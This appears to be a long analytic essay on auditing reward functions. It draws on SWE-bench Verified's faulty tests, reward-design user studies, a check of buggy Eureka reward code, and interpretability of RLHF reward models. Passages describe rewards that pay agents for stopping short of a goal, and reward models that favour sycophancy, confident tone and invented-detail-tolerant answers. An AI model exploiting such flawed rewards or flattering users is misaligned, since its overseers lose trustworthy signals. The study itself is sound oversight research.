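A better comparison is with programs that judge behaviour, as rewards do, and that people deliberately checked. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which language models fix real problems in public Python software. Each problem comes with tests, programs that run the proposed fix and report whether it passes. A faulty test can reject a good fix, much as a faulty reward can penalise good behaviour.

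OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually thorough attempt to remove such faults. OpenAI had 93 software developers, all of whom had passed a qualifying test, screen 1,699 problems. Three developers separately examined each problem and rated possible faults from 0 to 3. A rating of 2 or 3 from any of them excluded the problem. The screening removed 68% of the problems, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

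Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure its leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). That rate applies only to problems that were difficult for a strong model, but the 82 faulty problems make up at least 16% of the full benchmark, and three human reviewers had passed every problem in it.

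In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description did not mention. For example, one description specifies a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that made three repairs.

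The history of SWE-bench Verified supports both views of reward code. The tests were public and readable, and people had been paid to look for this kind of fault, yet many faults survived. But once the engineers looked closely, they could identify the line that caused a wrong rejection, such as an import statement, and explain why. If a neural network had graded the fixes, they could have collected wrong rejections in the same way, but they couldn't have traced them to a line of code.

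The auditors found the faults by checking problems that a model had repeatedly failed, rather than rereading all 500, and even then OpenAI needed several large rounds of human labelling. Successes gave no such sign of a fault. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve, and its reasoning on one of them included an unstated requirement recalled from the software's release notes. Automated reward searches have the same weakness because they keep the program with the highest score. They discard programs whose faults lower their scores, but a program whose fault raises its score may survive to the end without anyone having a reason to read it.

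## Whether experts can predict behaviour from reading a reward function

The argument for code assumes that a competent person who works out exactly what a reward program computes can then predict what an agent will do. In three small experiments, people trained in reinforcement learning attempted a similar task using rewards they could see in full. Many of these people failed, even when the whole reward consisted of four numbers.

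### The Hungry-Thirsty gridworld

The four-number reward is for Hungry-Thirsty, a small artificial world from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The world is a grid of squares with a few walls, food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

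The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it completely. They come in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

Written this way, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1].

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people to choose the reward function's four numbers, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. The participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, but the "experts" also included seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour, had to train at least three agents, and could win $10 for a result in the top ten.

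Every available algorithm could learn from the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], so participants did not need to shape it. Even so, 97% of them did, and they tried about four versions of the reward on average.

Booth and colleagues then checked whether each submitted reward described the task. They used value iteration, which calculates the best policy from the rules of the environment, so bad luck in training couldn't make a reward fail. A reward was valid if its best policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] did.

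Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid with them as far apart as possible. The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid, where the longest walk is 16 steps, and four of them wrote rewards that were valid in the far-apart layout. After seeing them struggle, the researchers switched to a 4×4 grid with a longest walk of nine steps, and 10 of the remaining 18 participants succeeded.

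Participants were supposed to write a reward that worked in every layout, but the positions changed at random each time they trained an agent, so someone who trained only a few agents may never have seen the hardest layout. That makes their failures more understandable, but an auditor reads code to learn about situations that nobody has tried.

The participants' comments as they worked show where many of them went wrong. Most (83%) at some point ranked the four states by how good each one is and gave the best state the highest number. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the number of visits to a state matters, though others may have considered this without saying so. Ranking the states would be enough if the agent could choose its state freely at every step, but in Hungry-Thirsty it has to move from one state to another and collects reward along the way.

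The same habit of ranking states by how desirable they are could also lead a reviewer to reject a good reward. In their original paper, Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for the best reward in a version of this world without a time limit and found [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It gives twice as much reward when the agent is fed but thirsty as when it is fed and not thirsty, which looks like a mistake to such a reviewer.

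### An agent that never eats

One participant in the study, P25, submitted the reward values [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 explained that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being hungry but not thirsty was better than being thirsty but not hungry, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The values match that ranking, but Booth and colleagues found that the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

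A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the agent drinks on every step, and that thirst still strikes with a probability of 0.1 and lasts until the next drink. The agent is then hungry but not thirsty on 90% of steps and hungry and thirsty on 10%, so staying at the water pays on average

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 0.17 per step.

Now suppose that the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty. It collects 0.3 on each step of the walk. It then eats for ten steps, the average wait for thirst, at 1.0 per step, and walks back hungry and thirsty at −1.0 per step. The round trip takes 28 steps and pays

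(9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0) / 28 = 3.7 / 28 ≈ 0.13 per step.

So even a successful trip earns less reward than staying at the water. Most trips fail, because the chance of becoming thirsty during a nine-step walk is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. When that happens, the agent has to walk back at −1.0 per step without having eaten.

The table extends the calculation to interrupted walks, to a layout with the food only three steps away, and to the reward that another participant, P23, submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. The figures are average rewards per step. They ignore discounting and the step the agent spends drinking after each trip, and they count the full reward for the last of the ten meals, although the agent is already thirsty by then. Correcting the reward for that meal slightly lowers the figures for trips but does not change the best choice in any layout.

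| What the agent does | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Food nine steps away, no interrupted walks | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Food nine steps away, with interrupted walks | −0.08 | 0.39 |
| Food three steps away, with interrupted walks | 0.40 | 0.66 |

By this estimate, both rewards make eating worthwhile when the food is three steps away but not when it is nine steps away. The reward function is the same at both distances and doesn't include distance. A reader who knew the four numbers would still need the map and the probability of thirst to predict the behaviour.

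P23's case is more worrying because P23 understood the danger. While working, P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, since the agent would rather collect it at the water than look for food. Yet the reward that Booth and colleagues list for P23 gives 0.5 in that state. They found it valid when food and water were in adjacent corners and invalid when they were in opposite corners. It is also harder to check by hand than P25's. A successful nine-step trip earns slightly more reward than staying at the water (0.50 against 0.45), so a reviewer who did the sum but forgot that the walk can be interrupted would have approved the reward.

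### The same reward with another algorithm

An agent may not learn the best policy for its reward, so knowing that policy is not enough to predict its behaviour. Booth and colleagues measured how much the outcome depends on the rest of the training setup. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 Hungry-Thirsty rewards, leaving out only those that were obviously wrong, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

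They compared rankings using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings of rewards under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Ignoring ties, a reward that did better than another at 0.99 therefore had only about a 54% chance of doing better at 0.8. Two other changes of discount factor and one change of learning rate gave correlations from 0.04 to 0.12.

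Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers ran four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written during their sessions, all valid in easy layouts. The correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, PPO and A2C.

Some of this disorder is probably noise, since many of the 5,196 rewards were poor and chance can easily reorder rewards that do about equally badly. But some differences were too large to be noise. The researchers trained 1,000 more agents per setting on the reward [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1], for 400,000 steps each. The agents were fed for an average of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 of those steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and roughly 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

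Even the scale of a reward may matter. Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. Dividing the second reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. But when Booth and colleagues trained agents on both with DDQN, another common algorithm, the agents were fed for an average of 138,092 steps during training with the first reward and 1,031 with the second. The two rewards differ in more than scale, so scale may not explain the whole gap, but a reviewer could hardly have predicted the gap from the reward values.

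P20 was not unusual. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. To predict what an agent will learn, an auditor therefore needs to know the algorithm and its settings, and ideally to have seen them work with similar rewards.

### Choosing the better of two rewards

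Booth's participants wrote their own rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, came closer to an audit because their participants judged rewards that others had written. They showed 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners pairs of Hungry-Thirsty rewards, most of them taken or adapted from Booth's study, and asked which one better matched an expert's preferences. The practitioners first took a quiz on the rules and played the game. They could consult the expert's ranking of 12 recorded trajectories and watch a video of each. To decide which answers were right, the researchers trained agents on every reward with three algorithms and a range of settings.

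When the participants saw only the two reward functions, they chose the better one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

The choices were not close calls. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better reward were fed for an average of about 30 to 52 of the 200 steps, and agents trained on the worse one for fewer than two. In one pair the rewards differed by a single number:

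- [−5.0, 0, 3.25, 5.0], which kept agents fed for about 32 steps
- [−5.0, 1.5, 3.25, 5.0], which kept them fed for about one

Staying at the water yields −0.5 per step under the first reward and 0.85 under the second, by the same calculation as for P25's reward.

The published list of pairs also partly supports the case for reward code. In the same 11 pairs, the worse reward function assigns a positive value when the agent is hungry but not thirsty, and the better one assigns zero or a negative value. A reader who checked only that number would have got all 11 right. The formulas therefore contained the information people needed, and three participants chose correctly every time from the rewards alone. The others might have done much better with a short lesson on how rewards accumulate, although nobody tested that. The researchers deliberately picked reward functions that rank states by their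 immediate value, so the list contains more misleading pairs of this kind than a random sample would.

In another part of the experiment, participants also saw each reward function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. They chose the better reward function 93% of the time with the score, and 95% of the time when they also saw a plot comparing the two rankings. They took about half as long with the score, but the difference was not statistically significant and does not count the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

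Participants could have simply picked the reward with the higher score, so this improvement doesn't show that they learned to foresee behaviour. The score was also unusually reliable because Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories by the task metric, the same measure they used to decide which reward was better. A human expert's ranking would contain mistakes and might leave out something important.

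The score also gives reward code no advantage, because computing it requires only the total reward for each recorded trajectory, which a neural network can supply as easily as a program can.

### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a harder version of the test in Lunar Lander, a simulator in which an agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, and 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, had to choose the weights themselves. They had a description and pseudocode for every term. They also watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred. The expert was one of the researchers, who had judged 148 pairs by eye.

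Participants submitted their weights without seeing an agent trained on them, because training would have taken too long. After each change, a screen showed the new total reward for both clips in every pair, so participants could check whether the preferred clip had the higher total. Five participants saw only these totals, and the other six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and counted how often the craft touched the landing pad with at least one leg. The average success rate was 0.20 for the group without the score and 0.63 for the group with it. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward succeeded every time.

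These averages come from very few people. In the group without the score, the five success rates average 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, the largest possible for five rates with that average. One participant's reward must have worked nearly every time, and the other four participants' rewards almost never. If one more participant had been as successful, the group's average would have doubled. The difference between the groups is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and its size is very uncertain.

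The four people who failed had advanced degrees and could read every term in the reward. They adjusted their weights repeatedly (about 50 times on average in that group) while watching how the totals changed, yet their final rewards almost never led to a landing on the pad.

An automatic method did at least as well as the people who had the score. Muslimani and colleagues fitted the eight weights to the expert's 148 judgments. Agents trained on the fitted rewards landed on the pad 50% of the time with the standard Bradley-Terry approach and 70% with a method that optimised a smooth version of the alignment score. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Both methods produce a learned reward that is also readable, since it consists of eight weights on named terms. Those weights would presumably be no easier to read than the ones participants chose by hand.

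### Knowing the weights and knowing the behaviour

Research on explaining robots to their users has found the same gap between knowing a reward function and predicting behaviour. Sanneman and Shah compared several ways of telling people what a robot's reward is. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), which set out the design of the experiment, they warned that people who know the reward's weights may fail to turn them into a plan.

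The results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) partly favour reward code. Showing people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards. The next best approach was an abstraction, which groups related features and describes them together. But people understood rewards with more features less well and found them more work. Giving people full or nearly full information also increased their workload. A reviewer may therefore be better off with the complete program than with any summary, but may still find a long program tiring and hard to follow.

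But "understanding" a reward can mean knowing its features and weights, or knowing what behaviour to expect from it. Sanneman (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the real one. A factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, separated them into two groups matching these two meanings. Someone can do well on one and badly on the other, as P25 might have done if asked to recite the four numbers and then predict what the agent would do.

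Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) used one measure from each group in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. To test knowledge of the weights, they asked people to rank features by importance and compared the order of every pair of features with the true order. The score is the number of pairwise orderings that appear in both rankings, divided by the number of distinct orderings that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, both rankings place A above B and A above C. The true ranking also places B above C, while the answer places C above B, so two of the four distinct orderings are shared and the score is 0.5.

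The participants saw simplified descriptions of rewards, some more accurate than others. In both of the study's tasks, people given more accurate descriptions ranked the features better. They also predicted behaviour better in the task about moving through a grid, but in the task about collecting coloured samples there was no significant link between more accurate descriptions and better predictions. The researchers suspect that the diagrams in the sample task were too complicated. An explanation can therefore improve what people know about a reward without measurably improving their predictions.

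Showing people how an agent's rewards add up may help them understand it, but perhaps not by itself. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes an experiment with 124 non-experts, who saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected to collect, maps of what it was paying attention to, both, or neither. Only seeing both clearly improved their understanding compared with seeing neither.

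### What a comparison with neural rewards would need

Only the two Hungry-Thirsty studies and the Lunar Lander study tested practitioners, 52 people in all if nobody took part twice. The rewards were hand-written formulas with four or eight numbers, far shorter than the generated programs for the robot hand. None of the three studies included generated code, which might be easier to judge because it usually has named components and comments, or harder because there is more of it and the comments may be wrong.

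None of these studies included a comparison group that audited a neural reward model either. The results show that people often fail to predict behaviour from a readable reward function, but not whether they would do better or worse with a neural one.

Hungry-Thirsty would be a poor task for testing whether reward code is easier to audit than a learned reward model. A neural network that received only the same two facts, whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, could produce at most four different rewards. An auditor could record the reward for each combination and have the same information as someone reading the code. A fair comparison would need a task with far too many states to list, such as turning a cube in a robot hand, where an auditor can still read a formula but can only sample a network's outputs. Value iteration over every state is also impractical in such a task,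 so the researchers would have to train agents to find out which predictions were right.

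## A line-by-line check of one published reward program

Eureka's short object-rotation program for a robot hand shows what a careful reader could find in generated code. Ma and colleagues print it in their main text to illustrate how GPT-4 revises its own rewards. They present the revisions as improvements in the caption and call the result "competent" in the text. They don't discuss the findings below, which come from putting numbers into the printed formulas.

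### What the program computes

The figure shows old and new code in a single listing, with each old line above its replacement. A reader has to separate the two versions, but Python overwrites a variable when a later line assigns it again, so running the whole listing would give the revised reward. That version uses four quantities:

- q and g, the object's orientation and the target orientation
- s, the speed at which the object is spinning
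- m, the distance from the object's centre to the nearest fingertip

(A plain-text copy of the figure has an unmatched bracket in the line for m, perhaps a copying error, but the variable's name makes the purpose clear.) The revised reward is:

rotation = exp(−30 · |q·g − 1| / 2)

distance = exp(−10m)

penalty = exp(−5(s − 0.5)) if s is above 0.5, otherwise 0

total = 0.5 · rotation + 0.3 · distance − 0.2 · penalty

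The earlier version had no speed penalty, used 20 instead of 30 in the rotation term, and added m itself to the reward.

The listing doesn't state what kind of numbers q and g are, but the rotation term makes sense only if they are quaternions. A quaternion describes an orientation with four numbers. For a turn of angle θ about some axis, three give the direction of the axis multiplied by sin(θ/2), and the fourth, the scalar part, is cos(θ/2). A human-written reward in the appendix confirms that q and g are quaternions, because it passes variables with the same names to quaternion functions. The documentation for a similar task in another simulator, MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose*, also lists both orientations as quaternions. It gives positions in metres and spin in radians per second, and the examples below assume the same units.

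### A speed penalty that fades as speed rises

The program subtracts nothing at speeds up to 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. At 0.51 it subtracts 0.19. The penalty then falls to 0.016 at a speed of 1.0 and 0.0001 at 2.0, so the agent loses almost no reward when the object spins fast.

Suppose the hand has to turn a cube by 90 degrees. At 0.6 radians per second, the turn takes 2.6 seconds and the penalty is 0.12 per step. At 2.0 radians per second, it takes 0.8 seconds and the penalty is 0.0001 per step. The total penalty is more than 3,000 times as large for the slower turn, even though the term is named `angular_velocity_penalty`.

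The mistake probably comes from reusing a pattern that works elsewhere in the program. A negative exponential is large when its input is small, which suits a reward for being close to something. Subtracting the same expression penalizes small excesses more than large ones. Eureka's prompt includes advice to use exponentials to keep rewards within a fixed range, but no warning about this case.

The same error appears in another program in the appendix, where GPT-4 adds a penalty for angular speeds above 5. GPT-4 describes this as penalizing large angular velocities, but the penalty shrinks as the speed rises, from 0.90 at 5.01 to 0.007 at 5.5.

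A reviewer could easily misread a log of the reward components here. If the average penalty falls towards zero during training, the hand may have learned to turn the object slowly, or it may be spinning the object so fast that the penalty has vanished. The reviewer would need a record of the rotation speed to tell which.

### Two descriptions of one orientation

Every orientation has two quaternions, q and −q. Turning a cube through 360 degrees returns it to its starting orientation but reverses the sign of its quaternion. The scalar part is the cosine of half the rotation angle, so it goes from cos 0° = 1 to cos 180° = −1.

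The rotation term treats these two descriptions as opposites. If q equals g, the product q·g is 1 and the term has its full value of 1. If q equals −g, the cube is in exactly the right orientation, but the product is −1 and the term is exp(−30), or about 0.0000000000001. The earlier version gave exp(−20), which is also practically zero. Turning the cube away from the target then slightly increases the reward, and the term reaches 1 only after a full extra turn.

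This matters if the simulator can return the cube's orientation with either sign. That can happen in a simulator that tracks the rotation continuously, because the sign then depends on how the cube reached that orientation. The task gives the hand one random target after another, so the cube may go through many turns in a run. If the signs disagreed at half of the targets, the hand would earn almost nothing from the rotation term for reaching those targets.

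Keeping the scalar part positive would prevent the problem at most targets, but not at those near a half turn. Turns of 179 and 181 degrees about the same axis are only 2 degrees apart. With positive scalar parts, their quaternions have a dot product of nearly −1, so the term again gives almost no reward.

Other programmers have allowed for both signs. *Franka Cube Pick*, an example script for the Isaac Gym simulator that Ma and colleagues used, multiplies its orientation error by the sign of the scalar part, which makes q and −q equivalent. A human-written reward in the Eureka appendix also avoids the problem by using only the length of the quaternion's vector part. These formulas suggest that the risk is real in this simulator, but they don't show how often the signs disagreed during Eureka's training runs.

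### A distance bonus with the wrong sign

The earlier version adds the distance to the nearest fingertip directly to the reward, so the reward increases as the fingers move away from the object. Moving from 5 to 20 centimetres away adds 0.15 per step. A perfect orientation gives 1.0, but about 82% of random targets are more than 90 degrees away, where its rotation term gives about 0.05 at most. Early in training, the hand could therefore gain more reward by backing away than by partly turning the object.

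The revision fixes the wrong sign. With exp(−10m), the term falls from 0.61 at 5 centimetres to 0.14 at 20 centimetres. The new code also limits the result to between 0 and 1, which has no effect because the exponential is already in that range. The figure labels the edit only as a change of functional form, not as a correction. Eureka's automatic loop can evidently repair a wrong sign without a human reader, although its revisions to this program also introduced the faulty speed penalty.

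### Tests that expose the faults

A reviewer can find each fault by changing one input and checking whether the total reward rises or falls. The tests in the table start with the object at the target and the nearest fingertip 5 centimetres away. The object is stationary except in the speed test.

| Version | Change | Total reward should | Total reward goes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | Speed rises from 1.0 to 2.0 | fall | 0.666 to 0.682 |
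| Revised | All four numbers in q change sign | stay the same | 0.682 to 0.182 |
| Earlier | Fingertip moves from 5 to 20 cm away | fall | 1.05 to 1.20 |
| Revised | Fingertip moves from 5 to 20 cm away | fall | 0.682 to 0.541 |

Only the last of the four tests gives the right result. None of them needs a simulator or a trained agent, and someone who knows what quaternions are could do them all with a calculator in a few minutes. The same tests could be run on a neural network that takes these inputs, but the formulas in the code help engineers choose which values to try. The minus sign inside the exponential is a reason to test high speeds, and the product q·g is a reason to test opposite signs.

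A reader who relies on the names could easily miss these faults. The program rewards rotation and closeness and subtracts a term called a penalty, as anyone would expect. Nothing in the paper indicates that anyone evaluated the terms before publication. Ma and colleagues released the paper in October 2023 and revised it in April 2024. The version history notes no correction, and the figure's caption has not changed since the first version. Readers may have pointed out the faults elsewhere, for instance in the issues on the code repository of the project's GitHub organisation, Eureka Research.

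The figure was meant to show the kinds of edits that GPT-4 makes, and checking the reward's correctness was a separate job. But the program appeared as an example of improvement in a paper with nine authors even though its speed penalty works backwards, so readable code evidently doesn't ensure that anyone checks the arithmetic.

### How much the faults mattered

Reading the program can establish that a term is wrong, but not how much harm it did. Ma and colleagues give no score for this program, but their results for related programs show how unreliable it would be to predict the harm from the code.

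The environment sets a new target whenever the object comes within 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, of the current one. Just outside that range, the revised rotation term is 0.98, which adds 0.49 to the total reward at each step. The new target is usually so far away that the term drops to almost zero, and the printed program contains no bonus for success. Unless the environment adds a bonus elsewhere, the hand would get more reward by holding the object just short of the target than by completing the task.

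The appendix includes a training log for a simpler reward, consisting only of the earlier rotation term, that creates the same incentive to hold the object just short of the target. By the end of training, the agents averaged about nine consecutive successes, so a reviewer who noticed the incentive and predicted that the policy would never succeed would have been wrong. The agents' rotation reward stayed near 0.3, whereas holding the object just short of the target would have given about 0.99. Perhaps the hand couldn't hold the object steadily enough, or training never discovered that strategy, but the log isn't enough to tell which.

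In the next round, GPT-4 added the backwards speed penalty with the threshold of 5, and the best score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The increase could be due to chance, because Ma and colleagues trained only one policy for each program during the search. The backwards penalty also may not have hurt the score, which counts successes. A hand that turns objects quickly can reach more targets, so a working penalty on fast spinning might have lowered the score. A search that selects by successes would then keep the faulty term, even if a designer wanted gentle handling.

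The code of another program for the same hand looks even worse. It sets p to the smaller of q·g and 1 − q·g, then computes the rotation term as exp(−p/2). A comment gives the range of p as 0 to 1, but the actual range is −1 to 0.5. The term equals 1 both when the object is at the target with q and g matching in sign and when the object is half a turn away. It is largest, at 1.65, when the object is at the target but q and g have opposite signs.

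That program scored 1.45 on a scale where 0 is training on the task metric itself and 1 is training on the human-written reward, though many reviewers would reject it. Ma and colleagues present it as a case where Eureka found a better reward that correlates negatively with the human one. The term may still guide the hand to the right orientation, only with the opposite sign, which the task metric presumably ignores. If so, the comment and the formula are both misleading even though the reward works.

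Measuring the harm from the faults in the main program would take new training runs. Researchers could correct one term at a time, train several policies on each version, and compare the number of successes and the object's speed. They could also record q·g at every success to count how often the hand reached the target with the opposite sign and lost the rotation reward.

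## What can be found out about a learned reward model

Anyone who has a learned reward model's weights can run the model on any input, as often as they like, and record every intermediate number. Researchers have learned a good deal about particular reward models this way. Supporters of reward code therefore overstate the problem when they call a learned reward a black box because nobody can read a network's weights.

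Most of this work concerns the reward models used to train chatbots. Such a model is usually a language model that takes a user's request and an answer, and whose last layer outputs a single number as the answer's score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

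### Early methods

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps from image recognition, which mark the pixels in a single image that most affect a network's output. They found that some learned rewards relied on incidental details of the environment, and that the maps often highlighted changes in reward that didn't matter.

Shaping terms, which cancel over a run, are one source of such changes. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore simplified a learned reward before plotting it, by searching the rewards equivalent to it for one that is easier to read. For example, the reward that gives the robot hand 0.9 per step for leaving a cube 90 degrees off consists only of shaping. Its simplest equivalent is zero everywhere, so plotting that version avoids misleading the reader.

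Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explained learned rewards with pairs of trajectories that differ in one stretch, along with the reward for each. They tested the explanations on a neural network standing in for a human reader. The explanations improved the network's predictions of the reward on new trajectories, but the predictions were still imperfect.

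### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor who samples a network's output may miss the inputs that matter. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by testing every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the word or word fragment that language models work with. Ten open-source reward models each scored every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

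The models disagreed, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while its Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code.

Both models also gave words for minority groups some of their lowest scores. The word "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the Llama-based model, below almost every piece of broken code. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalize such words because they appear mostly in answers that annotators rejected as unsafe. No designer would have written that rule into a program, and an auditor who tested only a few dozen sensible answers could easily have missed it.

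The search also found a bias towards common words. After allowing for how positive or negative each word is, more frequent words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models for "worst thing", five for "greatest thing" and only two for "best thing", although the last two phrases mean almost the same. An auditor who tried a single wording could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about several models.

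Chatbots rarely answer in one word, and the search can't easily be extended to longer answers because 128,000 tokens allow about 16 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to look for longer sequences with extreme scores, but this method finds examples without checking every sequence.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up, used the same search to study where such preferences come from. It describes systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Someone who read every human judgment behind a reward model would therefore still miss the values it inherited from the underlying language model.

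Other audits test for particular faults in full-length answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. They still found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), which earlier researchers had tried to remove. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether an answer had the style of a particular language model. Full-length answers are closer to real use than single words, but an auditor has to suspect a bias before testing for it.

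### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI's ARGO looks for faults that nobody has listed in advance, by having a language model describe a reward model in ordinary English. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, start with pairs of answers that the reward model has scored. The output is a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers. The search repeats four steps:

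1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
2. A second language model, the judge, uses each rubric to estimate how likely the first answer in a pair is to be better.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the writer to produce rubrics that bring the judge's estimates closer to the reward model's.
4. The results of earlier attempts go into the writer's next prompt.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs:

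KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and q is the judge's. If p is 0.8, the divergence is 0.09 when q is 0.6, and 0.33 when q is 0.4 and the judge therefore picks the second answer.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. One group resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. In the rubric for ordinary users, concrete output such as code or lists was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". That rubric also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The experts' rubric penalised invented details and claims to have done things the chatbot can't do. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, so the rubrics don't differ purely because of the groups' tastes.

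A third reward model scored the appearance of web pages. Its rubric ranked visual layout above working controls, and in one published example the model gave the higher score to a page with broken buttons. In this case, an auditor can confirm the rubric's description by looking at the page.

For ordinary users, the judge with the rubric agreed with the reward model on about 76% of pairs that the search had not used, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the pairs they disagreed on may have been near-ties, where a disagreement matters little, but others could reflect a preference that the rubric leaves out.

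The 76% is also a result for the rubric and the judge together. A person may apply a criterion such as "matches user tone" differently from the judge, and Sodhi and colleagues did not test human readers. The figure doesn't show that every criterion is right either, because a rubric can do well overall even if some of its criteria are useless or mistaken.

Early rubrics for the expert group contained explicit rules, such as a cap on the total score for an answer with invented citations. Later ones dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreement rose. This is awkward for auditors, because the rubrics that described the reward model better were less explicit about how the criteria trade off. In reward code, a reader can see those trade-offs in the weights.

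### Looking at what training rewarded

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, do recover weights. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward scores and also a series of checkpoints, copies of the chatbot saved at intervals during training. It approximates the reward by a function of a few objectives in plain language, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

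r(x, y) ≈ w₁ · o₁(x, y) + w₂ · o₂(x, y) + … + wₖ · oₖ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each o is a score from 0 to 1 for an objective such as conciseness. The method adds one objective at a time. It finds prompts where the current sum predicts the reward worst, shows a language model how the answers changed during training, and asks what trend it sees. It then keeps the suggestion that reduces the error most, provided that other language models can score it consistently from its description.

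Chen and colleagues report that the sums capture over 90% of reward behaviour in popular open-source reward models. In a case study on safety training, the method revealed that the reward also encouraged more permissive answers about illegal acts, an effect that other methods rarely detected.

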